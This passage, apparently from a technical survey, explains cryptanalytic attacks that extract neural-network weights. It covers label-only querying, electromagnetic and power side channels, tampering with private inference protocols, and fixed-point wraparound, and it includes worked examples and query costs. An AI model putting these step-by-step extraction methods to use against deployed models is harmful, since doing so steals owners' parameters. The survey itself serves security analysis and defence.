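Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. They tested agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the figures don't directly measure how often the copies agree on real digits or clothes. The recovered weights are stronger evidence of success, because the largest error in any hidden neuron's normalised signature was less than 0.00001.

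The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends, at about 265,000 per bend. For each one, the attacker has to measure the direction of the boundary on both sides by finding 1,568 numbers to high precision from yes-or-no answers.

The attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter on the four-layer networks, which have about 13,500 parameters, and about 7.5 million per parameter on the six-layer networks. SEEK, the tampering attack on labels, needed 45.8 queries per parameter. At 1,000 queries per second, extracting a four-layer network would take two months, and extracting a six-layer network would take more than three years.

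The twentyfold increase from four to six layers reflects how many bends Ito and colleagues chose to collect, so it isn't a measured minimum. There is still reason to expect steep growth. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Ito and colleagues, which found that certain unusual neurons take exponentially more queries to extract as networks get deeper. An attack that runs in polynomial time on well-behaved networks may therefore take longer than polynomial time on trained ones.

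### Physical readings of ReLU states

An attacker with physical access to the device may be able to measure whether a neuron is on instead of inferring it from the output. Coqueret and colleagues used electromagnetic signals from a microcontroller to tell whether individual ReLUs were on or off. This lets the attacker search directly for a chosen neuron's threshold points, without relying on how that neuron affects the label, and then treat the network as a series of separate linear problems.

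Coqueret and colleagues extracted a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of MobileNetv1, an image classifier designed for small devices. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs respectively. Agreement was higher in the label-only attack, but these networks were far larger, and MobileNetv1 includes pooling and other layers that the label-only attack didn't cover. The copies were also good enough to prepare other attacks, since more than 95% of the adversarial examples made with them also fooled the original models.

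The attack requires physical access to the device and knowledge of the model's architecture, but no training data. It is therefore much more of a concern for models inside cameras, drones or medical instruments than for models on a provider's own servers.

Reading a model's weights from a device's power consumption is a different task from reading whether a ReLU is on. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of weight recovery in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, using noise-free measurements. Fewer than ten power recordings recovered a key of AES, a standard encryption method, but 150,000 did not recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly. An approximate copy with the same accuracy took only about 5,000 recordings. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million.

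## What stays unknown however many queries are made

Better algorithms may reduce the billions of queries that some of these attacks need, but no algorithm can recover a fact that never affects the output, such as the scale of a neuron's weights. Other facts, such as the weights of a neuron that almost never switches, do affect the output and can be learned, but take many queries. A client that tampers with a private inference protocol can learn most facts of both kinds.

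### Scale and order

Take the network from the previous section:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 6, and divide its outgoing weight by 6:

0.5 ReLU(6x₁ − 12x₂ + 6) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight a by c leaves the network's output the same for every input. The neuron's input to the ReLU changes from t to ct, and ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t), because both sides equal ct when t is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron therefore contributes (a/c) · c ReLU(t) = a ReLU(t), as before. A negative c would not work, because it would switch the neuron on where it used to be off.

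Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output either, because the output is a sum and its terms can be added in any order. In a larger network, swapping two neurons means swapping their rows of W and entries of b, and the matching columns of the next layer's weights.

*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) gives the general form for any hidden layer with weights W and biases b. If D is a diagonal matrix with one positive diagonal entry per neuron, then replacing W and b with DW and Db multiplies the layer's outputs by D. Replacing the next layer's weights V with VD⁻¹ cancels this, so all later values stay the same.

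An attacker who only chooses inputs can therefore get a functionally equivalent model at best. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. Ito and colleagues, for example, rescale each hidden neuron's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This turns the weights (1, −2) into (0.447, −0.894), the bias into 0.447 and the outgoing weight into 6.71.

Only a small part of the information in the parameters stays unknown. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) counts the independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change a network's function. For almost every fully connected architecture, the highest possible count is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The digit network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 logits has 101,770 parameters, so its outputs can determine at most 101,642 independent numbers.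 The other 128 are the scale factors. The order of the hidden neurons also stays unknown, and 128 neurons have about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders.

### Networks with further equivalents

Some networks have equivalents that differ in more than scale and order. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
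- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

All three neurons have opposite signs in the two networks, but the outputs are equal for every input. For example, at (0, 0), the first network gives 0 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 and the second gives 2 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −6.

The reason is the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t from the previous section, where flipping one neuron left a linear term that the network couldn't absorb. Flipping all three neurons here leaves the terms x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1. They add up to −4, a constant that the output bias can absorb, so an attacker who got all three signs wrong would still have a perfect copy.

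This example depends on an exact cancellation, which training is unlikely to produce. Ramakrishnan proves that any network with one hidden layer is arbitrarily close to networks whose only equivalents come from rescaling and reordering neurons. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey, cites an earlier result that further equivalents require two neurons with the same threshold points. That can't be right as stated, because the example above has further equivalents even though its three neurons switch on and off along three different lines.

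According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody has a general description of which sets of weights compute the same function in networks with more than one hidden layer. Rolnick and Kording (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that randomly chosen weights have a positive probability of producing a network with equivalents beyond those obtained by rescaling and reordering its neurons. Grillo and Montúfar found that this can happen even when no neuron could be removed without changing the function. An attacker therefore can't assume that a copy with perfect outputs has the original weights, even after allowing for scale and order.

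### Neurons that never switch

Dead neurons are the simplest cause of further equivalent networks. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer receives h₁ and h₂, the outputs of two ReLUs, which are never negative. If its weights are (−1, −2) and its bias is −0.5, its pre-activation is never above −0.5, so it always outputs 0. Changing its weights to (−3, −1) would not affect the network's output, and its outgoing weights could take any value. The attacker cannot detect the neuron and leaves it out, which does not affect the copy's output.

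Whether a neuron is dead can depend on which inputs the service accepts. A first-layer neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −3 is on at (2, 2), but it is dead if the service accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack tested on arbitrary inputs may therefore find neurons that a real customer could not.

An always-on neuron does affect the output, but its ReLU never changes anything. Its contribution is linear and merges with that of any other always-on neuron in the layer. Here are two different pairs, again with inputs that are never negative:

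| Pair | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 | 3h₁ + h₂ + 2 | 4h₁ + 3h₂ + 3 |
| Another network | 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 | 2h₁ + 2h₂ + 2 | 4h₁ + 3h₂ + 3 |

A neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs gets the same sum in both networks, but rescaling or reordering can't turn one pair into the other.

A second neuron in the next layer wouldn't settle the question. If its weights on the first pair are 1 and 2, its input is 7h₁ + 4h₂ + 5. The other network can match this with weights of 3 and 0.5, which give 7h₁ + 4h₂ + 4, and a bias that is 1 higher for that neuron.

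When a layer has hundreds of inputs, the weights of two always-on neurons are two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Different neurons in the next layer receive different mixtures of the two, so the attacker can work out the plane that contains both. But the attacker can't tell which directions in that plane are the real weights, because any two independent directions in it would explain the outputs equally well.

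If k neurons are always on, the attacker can't determine the k² numbers that describe how to mix their weights, or their k biases, which merge into the next layer. For 13 such neurons, this leaves 182 unknown numbers instead of 13 scale factors.

### When a switch is possible but rare

Many neurons in a trained network fall between these extremes, switching only on very unusual inputs. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025), Ito, Miura and Todo used such neurons to challenge the claim that an attacker can extract a network from labels in polynomial time.

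That claim, which Carlini and other colleagues made at Eurocrypt 2025, relies on finding at least two bends in the class boundary for each neuron. If a neuron is on for a fraction p of random inputs, then two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its threshold with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% for a neuron that is on half the time, but 0.0002% for one that is off once in a million inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability.

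Experiments on 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, measured how often the neurons in each layer were on and off. The frequency for the neuron that was on least often and the frequency for the one that was off least often both fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who waits for every neuron to switch therefore needs exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper, and no number of queries would be enough for a neuron that never switches.

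If a neuron has stayed on for a billion queries, an attacker can't tell by experiment whether it is always on or would turn off at the next query.

The result is a measurement on one type of network and does not prove that all label-only attacks take exponential time. The networks were also plain stacks of fully connected layers, whereas many image classifiers have normalisation layers, which re-centre the hidden values and might make extreme neurons less common. The result still undermines the assumption behind the polynomial-time claim, and earlier researchers had little evidence for that assumption in deep networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had reported finding no always-on neurons in their model, and Carlini and colleagues had called them rare.

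### What one missing neuron does to the next layer

An attacker can miss a dead neuron without harm, but missing an always-on neuron makes some of the weights recovered for the next layer wrong. The missing neuron's output varies with the same inputs as its neighbours' outputs, so the attacker attributes part of its effect to the neighbours.

Ito, Miura and Todo measured this by leaving out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but this doesn't help an attacker who can't choose the target's width.

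They avoid the problem with a method called cross-layer extraction, which doesn't need the neuron to switch. Take the always-on pair from the table, and suppose the same layer contains an ordinary neuron that the attacker has already recovered, r = ReLU(h₁ − h₂). A neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation

2r + (4h₁ + 3h₂ + 3) − 9

which is zero when 2r + 4h₁ + 3h₂ = 6. The attacker has recovered the earlier layers, so it can calculate h₁, h₂ and r at each bend that this neuron causes, and solve for the coefficients 2, 4 and 3 up to a common factor. The 4 and 3 describe the pair's combined contribution.

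The attacker needs bends on both sides of r's threshold. The condition is 6h₁ + h₂ = 6 where r is on and 4h₁ + 3h₂ = 6 where r is off, and the attacker cannot separate r from the pair with either equation alone. In tests on trained networks, three bends were enough to tell whether they all came from the same neuron in layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and four were enough in layers of 64.

To recover the plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more than two always-on neurons, the attacker repeats this for at least as many next-layer neurons as there are always-on neurons. The attacker then chooses any suitable set of weights for the always-on neurons and removes their ReLUs in the copy. If there is only one always-on neuron, the attacker gets its signature, and its sign and bias don't matter.

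Ito, Miura and Todo tested this on fourth layers with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons. The method found the correct number of always-on neurons each time, and the recovered directions were within an angle of about 10⁻⁸ of the true ones. The test assumed that the attacker could locate every bend without error. Ito, Miura and Todo describe both their attack and the one it improves on as entirely theoretical.

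The copy is correct as long as the neurons that the attacker classified as dead or always-on stay that way. If there are 20 of them and each changes state on at most one input in a million, the copy is correct on at least 99.998% of inputs. This guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the distribution that the attacker used, typically random noise, and a neuron that never changes state on noise might do so often on photographs.

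In their complete label-only attack of September 2026, Ito and colleagues found no always-on neurons, so they used the cross-layer method only for unreachable weights. Of the 320 hidden neurons in the four networks, they left out 4 that were rarely active. These networks had only four or six hidden layers, so the results give little evidence of how well the attack would work on the extreme neurons of a 20-layer network.

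### Why tampering reveals more than the function

A tampering client can distinguish networks that give the same output for every input. Each row of this table compares two such networks using a single tampered query. The first two rows use the two-class network from the first section, and the others use the examples above.

| Difference between the networks | Tampered query | One network | The other |
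|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron's weights doubled, outgoing weights halved | ERASE the hidden layer, inject (1, 0) | logits 0 and 2 | logits −0.5 and 2.5 |
| The two neurons swapped | ERASE the hidden layer, inject (1, 0) | logits 0 and 2 | logits 3 and 5 |
| All three signs flipped | PASS every neuron | output −10 | output −6 |
| Different always-on pairs | Set h to (1, 0), keep only the first neuron | 2 sent on | 3 sent on |
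| Dead neuron with weights (−1, −2) or (−3, −1) | Set h to (1, 0), PASS the neuron | −1.5 sent on | −3.5 sent on |

The first row is the test from the section on logits, where an injected 1 fixes the scale. The order of the neurons is fixed too, because the client changes a share at a particular position. Changing the first share changes the first neuron, provided the server keeps the neurons in the same order across queries.

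The client can also read a dead neuron. If the client sets h to zero, the neuron's pre-activation equals its bias of −0.5. A client that sees logits can use PASS to send this value to the next layer, and one that sees only labels can measure it with Chen and Fan's tie test. Setting h to (−1, 0) would turn the neuron on without shifting it, because the pre-activation would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. No honest query can do this, because the previous ReLU never outputs a negative number.

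The proof that scale and order have no effect on the model's outputs still holds, because it applies to the function from input to output. The tampering client queries a larger function that also takes the shifts as inputs, and the model's own function is the special case in which every shift is zero. Two networks can agree when every shift is zero but differ otherwise. For the digit network, an attacker who chooses only inputs can determine at most 101,642 independent numbers, while a tampering client that receives logits can determine all 101,770 parameters, provided every hidden neuron has a non-zero outgoing weight.

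Even by tampering, the client can't separate a convolution from its normalisation. If it sees only labels, it also can't find the additive constants in the last layer.

Hiding the neurons' scale and order does little for an owner who fears a rival product, because neither affects the copy's predictions. The dead neurons could matter more, because some may switch on if the owner later uses the model on a new kind of image, and only a copy that includes them would still match the original.

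### Reading a recovery claim

High agreement on test inputs doesn't show that an attacker has the weights, so Biswas and colleagues report agreement and weight recovery separately. In the September 2026 attack, the lowest agreement, 98.477%, was on a four-layer MNIST network from which the attack had recovered every neuron. Agreement was higher, at 99.948%, on a six-layer MNIST network with three neurons missing, so ranking the two by agreement would put the less complete recovery first. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and missing neurons as possible reasons for disagreement, but missing neurons can't explain the lower figure.

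How often a copy agrees with the target also depends on the test inputs. If the target assigns most random-noise images to the same class, a copy that always predicts that class will agree with it on most of them without containing any of its weights. Agreement on real images is more relevant to an owner worried about a competing service.

Comparing weights directly can make a correct recovery look wrong. The neuron at the start of this section, with weights (6, −12) and bias 6, looks very different from the original, with weights (1, −2) and bias 1, but it is a perfect recovery if its outgoing weight is scaled down to match. A fair comparison requires matching up the neurons, rescaling their weights to the same length, checking the signs and then reporting the largest remaining error. For always-on neurons, it requires comparing the planes instead of the individual weights.

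An assessor should also check which neurons the researchers excluded before calculating the error. "All active neurons recovered" may leave out a neuron that is active on only 1% of random noise inputs but on most pictures of one disease. If researchers say they found the "exact weights" with an attack that only involves choosing inputs, this can only mean exact up to scale and order. The same claim may be literally true for a tampering attack.

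## How the activation function and the number format change the attack

The tampering attacks use the ReLU to erase some hidden values and pass others. Many networks use other activation functions, but the client can shift the inputs to those functions too. The attack also works on them if one shift makes the function erase a hidden value and another makes it pass the value on.

### Which activations erase and which pass

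In this table, t is the value that reaches the activation, including the client's shift.

| Activation | Formula | Far below zero | Far above zero | Erases | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 0 | t | yes | yes |
| ReLU6 | ReLU with a ceiling of 6 | 0 | 6 | yes | only in a window 6 wide |
| Leaky ReLU, slope a | t if positive, otherwise at | at | t | no | yes |
| GELU | tΦ(t) | close to 0 | close to t | nearly | nearly |
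| SiLU, or swish | t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | close to 0 | close to t | nearly | nearly |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | close to 0 | close to 1 | nearly | no |
| Square | t² | t² | t² | no | no |

These verdicts come from the formulas, not from experiments. Chen and Fan tested SEEK only on a ReLU network, but they say it would work "in essentially the same manner" with ReLU6 or leaky ReLU. For swish, they suggest moving the input into the range where the function is linear.

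GELU multiplies t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) defines it. Since Φ(−6) is about 0.000000001,

- GELU(−6) = −0.000000006
- GELU(6) = 5.999999994

At six units from zero, GELU differs from ReLU by about 6 billionths, and the gap shrinks further out. If no pre-activation exceeds B in absolute value, D = B + 6 is enough. For the layer with pre-activations (2, 0, −1, 4), the client can use D = 10, as it did with ReLU.

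SiLU approaches the same limits more slowly. It gives −0.015 at −6 and 5.985 at 6, and the client needs a shift of about B + 20 to reduce the error to 4 × 10⁻⁸. *ARES* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a different attack, which reconstructs training examples from a model's training updates. The attacker scales up the weights to push the inputs of GELU and SiLU away from zero, so that both functions act like a ReLU.

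With ReLU6, PASS erases values instead of preserving them if D is too large. Adding 10 to (2, 0, −1, 4) puts every value above the ceiling of 6, so all four outputs are 6. Adding 1 gives (3, 1, 0, 5), which ReLU6 leaves unchanged, and the client can subtract 1 afterwards. The client chooses a separate shift for each neuron, so it needs to know each value only to within 3 in either direction.

### Subtracting queries with leaky ReLU

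A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope a, often 0.01, so the client can't erase a value. It can still compare two shifts of the same hidden value y:

- up by D, then subtract D after the activation: y + D − D = y
- down by D, then add aD after the activation: a(y − D) + aD = ay

The difference is (1 − a)y. If the client passes every later layer, the logits change by this amount times the neuron's known effect on them. The other neurons contribute equally to both queries, so their contributions cancel.

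Suppose the network from the section on logits, with four hidden neurons and two logits, has an activation with a slope of 0.1. The output weights are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and the pre-activations are again (2, 0, −1, 4).

| Positions pushed down | Values sent on | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0, −1, 4) | 4 and −5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.2, 0, −1, 4) | 2.2 and −5 |

The logits differ by 1.8 and 0. Dividing by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 gives 2 and 0, the values of y₁ and y₂. Subtracting their contribution from the first query leaves 2 and −5 for positions 3 and 4, the same masked equations as before. The client still needs only two queries for this input.

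ERASE on the layer before the target needs a similar correction, because that layer now sends on a times its hidden values along with whatever the client injects. The client can find a column of weights by comparing a query that injects 1 with one that injects nothing. For the bias b, suppose a target neuron's pre-activation is p when the client passes the previous layer and q when it pushes that layer down. Then p = s + b and q = as + b, where s is the previous layer's contribution, so

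b = (q − ap)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, p = 3.5 and q = 0.8, the bias is (0.8 − 0.35)/0.9 = 0.5.

The tie test for services that return only labels stays the same for positive values. For a negative value, the client must now also subtract a·s after the activation. In both cases, the tie breaks once s exceeds the absolute value of the hidden value, and the effect is 1 − a times as large as with ReLU.

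A slope a close to 1 would make all these differences small and magnify rounding errors, tenfold when a = 0.9. But such a function is almost linear, so it provides little of the nonlinearity that an activation is meant to add. Keeping the slope secret doesn't help either, because the client can measure it. Once a neuron is far below zero, a is the ratio of the logit change from raising d by 1 to the change from raising g by 1.

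### Sigmoid and square activations

A sigmoid turns every input into a number between 0 and 1. At −20 it outputs about 0.000000002, so the client can erase a value and inject another. But it can't pass arbitrarily large values, because any two outputs differ by less than 1.

Near zero, the sigmoid is close to 0.5 + t/4. For an input of 0.1, the sigmoid gives 0.52498 and the approximation gives 0.525, so a small value passes through at about a quarter of its size. After ten such layers it would be about a million times smaller, which is too small for most number formats.

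A client can still measure hidden values without PASS. In a reference query, it erases one neuron and injects 0.5. It then stops erasing the neuron and varies d until the logits match the reference or, if it sees only labels, until the same tie holds. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so y = −d at the match. The attack is slower with a sigmoid because each value takes a search instead of one equation per logit.

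A square activation can't erase anything, since (y + d)² depends on y for every d. It can't pass y exactly either, because the result contains y². However, the client can again subtract two queries:

(y + d)² − (y − d)² = 4dy

For y = 3 and d = 2, (y + d)² − (y − d)² is 25 − 1 = 24, and dividing by 4d = 8 gives y = 3. This subtraction works directly only in the last hidden layer, because later squares would mix the terms. In the other layers, a large shift d can approximate PASS. After the client subtracts d² from (y + d)², 2dy + y² remains, and 2dy dominates when d is large.

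The protocol matters more than the activation function here. CryptoNets used squaring as its activation function, but it ran entirely under homomorphic encryption, so its client had no hidden shares to shift. Chen and Fan note that efficient homomorphic encryption schemes can't handle networks with more than three or four layers.

### Smooth activations when the attacker only chooses inputs

An attacker who can only choose inputs looks for threshold points, where the output bends. Leaky ReLU still bends there, but the slope changes by 1 − a instead of 1. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended input-only extraction to leaky ReLU and several other functions, using either raw outputs or labels alone.

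GELU and SiLU are smooth, so they have no sharp bend for an attack to find. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) still recovered weights and biases from networks with these and other smooth activations. Their attack applies to functions that are almost linear outside a narrow region. It compares neighbouring linear zones and uses higher-order derivatives, which describe how the slope changes.

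A single neuron shows why this works. Suppose the output is 3 GELU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). Far on one side of the threshold, the gradient is close to (0, 0), and far on the other it is close to (3, −6), as with ReLU. Closer to the threshold, the attacker can use second derivatives, which here form the grid

2.39 · (1, −2; −2, 4)

at the threshold itself, where the semicolon separates the two rows. Each row is a multiple of the weights (1, −2). The weights (−1, 2) would produce the same grid, so this measurement doesn't reveal the sign.

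The sign is still missing with GELU and SiLU, because both satisfy f(t) − f(−t) = t, as ReLU does. But a neuron's scale now affects the output. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, but the same change alters the output of a GELU neuron, since GELU(2) is 1.95 and 2 GELU(1) is 1.68. An input-only attacker can therefore learn about the scale of a neuron with a smooth activation, which is impossible with ReLU. Asselineau and colleagues also found signatures easier to recover for several activations than for ReLU, and could identify an activation that the owner had kept secret.

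In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used second derivatives to attack small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. With 8,193 queries to one feed-forward layer, they recovered weight directions whose average cosine with the true ones was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. Copies that kept these directions and learned the remaining parameters agreed with the original classifiers on more than 92% of predictions. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so the recovery was far less accurate than the best ReLU extractions. The attacker also needed to choose the layer's input and see its raw output, which an ordinary web service doesn't allow.

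Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply an activation by a second weighted sum. If g and u are the two sums, the unit computes SiLU(g) · u. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, found that querying both x and −x helps to recover the missing sign. Without biases, reversing the input reverses g and u, and the two outputs add up to

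SiLU(g) · u − SiLU(−g) · u = gu

For g = 2 and u = 3, the sum is 6. It would be −6 if g had the opposite sign.

On Qwen language model blocks run at high precision, the copy's outputs had a median error below 0.001%. In four tests with coarser number formats, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight. Shi and Fu had direct access to each block. They describe how to obtain a block's responses from a complete model's outputs as an unsolved problem.

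A client that tampers with a private inference protocol might not need second derivatives for a gated unit. If the protocol splits the gate's output into shares before multiplying it by u, the client can replace that output with 1, and the unit then passes u unchanged.

### Does leaky ReLU expose more neurons?

In October 2026, Biswas and colleagues compared recovery from ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. Their largest synthetic target had four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Over eight runs with different random searches, the leaky ReLU version exposed 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer, while the ReLU version exposed none.

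Dead neurons are a plausible explanation. The ReLU network had two neurons in its third layer that stayed off on more than 200,000 test inputs. An attacker has no equation for the weights that lead out of such neurons, and the program rejected any fourth-layer neuron whose direction wasn't unique. With a leaky slope of 0.01, a neuron below zero still passes on a hundredth of its value, so those weights still affect the network's output.

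However, the experiment's program read gradients, hidden values and the true weights of earlier layers, none of which a label-only service reveals. For leaky ReLU, it also relaxed the uniqueness test and kept candidates that sufficiently matched the true neuron. This change may explain some of the gap, because a real attacker couldn't compare candidates with the true neuron.

The advantage also disappeared on the smallest network, which had eight neurons per layer. Its deepest layer had an average of 4.9 exposed neurons with ReLU and 3.3 with leaky ReLU. Each comparison used only one trained network per activation, so differences in training could also have affected the result.

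Exposing more neurons didn't necessarily produce a much better copy. On CIFAR-10, the program accepted 807 of 832 neurons for leaky ReLU and 499 for ReLU, but the copies agreed with their targets on only 58% and 56% of inputs, respectively. This is weak evidence that choosing ReLU over leaky ReLU protects a model.

### Fixed-point numbers limit the shift

Private inference protocols usually store numbers in fixed-point format, in which the last bits of an integer represent the fraction (*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, 2025). With 32 bits, 16 of them fractional, neighbouring numbers are 1/65,536 apart. Values run from −32,768 to just below 32,768, and numbers outside this range wrap around. For example, 32,770 becomes 32,770 − 65,536 = −32,766.

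This puts an upper bound on the shift, since D plus the largest pre-activation must stay below 32,768. Suppose the client uses D = 32,766 to pass a hidden value of 4. The sum wraps to −32,766, the ReLU outputs zero, and subtracting D leaves −32,766 instead of 4. With the same D, ERASE turns a hidden value of −4 into −32,770, which wraps to 32,766 and passes through the ReLU instead of being zeroed.

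The client can usually stay well within the limit. The first-layer example in the section on shifts needed a D of only 30, and GELU would need 34. The limit is tighter for a square activation because d² also has to fit, so the largest whole-number shift is 181. At that shift, PASS on a hidden value of 3 would have a relative error of 3/362, or 0.8%.

Multiplication can tighten the bound further, because the product of two numbers with 16 fractional bits has 32 fractional bits until the protocol truncates it. In a 32-bit format, that would leave no bits for the integer part, so the protocol needs a wider format for products. With 64 bits, a sum of products can reach about 2.1 billion before it wraps. An assessor looking for the largest usable shift should therefore check the format inside the linear layers as well as at the activation.

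### Turning wraparound into information

Coarsely rounded outputs seriously hinder attacks that compare nearby outputs. Shi and Fu's high-precision method estimates each second derivative by combining four outputs and dividing by 4h², with a step h of about 0.003. If a service rounded its outputs to 16 fractional bits, the rounding alone could change the result by 0.85, while the entries in the GELU example are only 2.39 to 9.57 in size. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that even much finer rounding, to multiples of 2⁻³¹ (about half a billionth), broke the original form of the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues.

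Zhang and colleagues exploited the fixed-point format. When a hidden value wraps, it jumps from one end of the range to the other, which can make the output jump too. An attacker can detect this jump even if the activation is smooth. Zhang and colleagues report that wraparound let them recover all the parameters at much lower precision than the method of Asselineau and colleagues, which needs high precision and may recover only some of them.

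The following derivation uses a neuron with weights (4, −8) and bias 4 in the 32-bit format to show what a jump can reveal. The attacker sets one input to zero and varies the other.

| Input varied | Jumps at | Distance between jumps | 65,536 divided by the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −8,193 and 8,191 | 16,384 | 4 |
| x₂ | −4,095.5 and 4,096.5 | 8,192 | 8 |

The pre-activation changes by exactly 65,536 from one jump to the next, so the last column gives the magnitude of each weight. The pre-activation is zero halfway between the jumps, at x₁ = −1 for the first input and x₂ = 0.5 for the second. The bias must therefore equal the first weight and be −0.5 times the second, so it has magnitude 4 and the two weights have opposite signs. This leaves only the overall sign unknown, whereas an ordinary threshold point of a ReLU neuron would leave the scale unknown too.

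An attacker has to submit very large inputs to cause these jumps. A web service that accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1 would block those inputs. In a semi-honest private inference protocol, the input arrives encrypted, so the server can't check its size unless the designers add a separate test.

A tampering client can raise d until y + d reaches the edge of the range, so it doesn't need large inputs. If the protocol lets the value wrap silently, a sigmoid's output then drops from 1 to 0. If the drop occurs at d = 32,764.8, the hidden value is 32,768 − 32,764.8 = 3.2. The abrupt drop lets the client find the hidden value even when the activation function has no bends.

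Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 and eight expansive networks, whose layers widen. They extracted every parameter of the expansive networks that used smooth, unbounded activations. GELU and SiLU fit that description, but the sigmoid does not because its output is bounded.

### How errors grow with depth

When the service returns logits, the client solves for hidden values through the combined weights of all the later layers. Multiplying the weights of many layers can make this calculation very sensitive to rounding. The condition number, which measures this sensitivity, is the largest factor by which a grid of weights can stretch a list of numbers, divided by the smallest such factor. If it is 1,000, a relative error in the outputs can become up to 1,000 times larger in the recovered inputs.

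Suppose each later layer has two neurons and turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 0.9h₂, 0.9h₁ + h₂), and the client passes every activation. Each layer then multiplies the sum h₁ + h₂ by 1.9 and the difference h₁ − h₂ by 0.1.

| Layers | Sum multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 3 | 6.859 | 0.001 | 6,859 |
| 5 | 24.76 | 0.00001 | 2,476,099 |

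After five layers, a difference of 1 between the hidden values has shrunk to 0.00001, which is less than one step of the 16-bit fraction. The client therefore can't distinguish hidden values of (1, −1) from (0, 0), although the equations have a unique solution in exact arithmetic. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits, the client would stop being able to detect the difference after about 13 layers.

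Masking avoids relying on the tiny difference, but takes two queries instead of one. If the client keeps only the first neuron, both outputs are about 12.38 times its value, which is easy to read. The client can then do the same for the second neuron.

The earlier estimate for ResNet-18, at least 21,800 queries before the output layer, assumed that the client could solve for 512 neurons at once. If poor conditioning meant the client had to solve for one neuron at a time, the attack would need about 11.2 million queries, which would take just over a year at 2.9 seconds each. Solving for groups of fewer than 512 neurons would require a number of queries between these two figures.

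*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* reports a different remedy for poor conditioning in its attack on shuffled transformer values. The attacker made 16 times as many queries as the model's largest dimension to calculate the matrix inverse more accurately. Fixed-point rounding errors also helped the attacker, who used them to produce hidden values close to one another.

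SEEK's tie test avoids the problem because it doesn't solve through the later layers. In the five-layer example, changing either neuron by 1 moves both outputs by about 12.38, which is easy to detect unless the two tied classes respond equally.

An attacker who can only choose inputs has less control over conditioning. Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in a recovered direction is at most twice the measurement error divided by the smallest non-zero stretch factor of the equations. Leaky ReLU can keep that factor above zero where ReLU would remove an equation, but the factor may still be tiny. For example, a signal that passes through four leaky neurons with negative inputs, each with a slope of 0.01, shrinks to a hundred-millionth of its size.

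Qaiss and colleagues found that later operations can remove errors in the finished copy. For example, if a wrong weight changes a pre-activation from −2 to −5, the ReLU still outputs zero.

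## Defences and how well they hold

Protocols for private inference can let the server detect a client that tampers with hidden values. These checks can't catch a customer who only sends inputs and reads answers, because that customer breaks no rule. Proposed defences against such ordinary queries have worked less well.

### Authenticated shares

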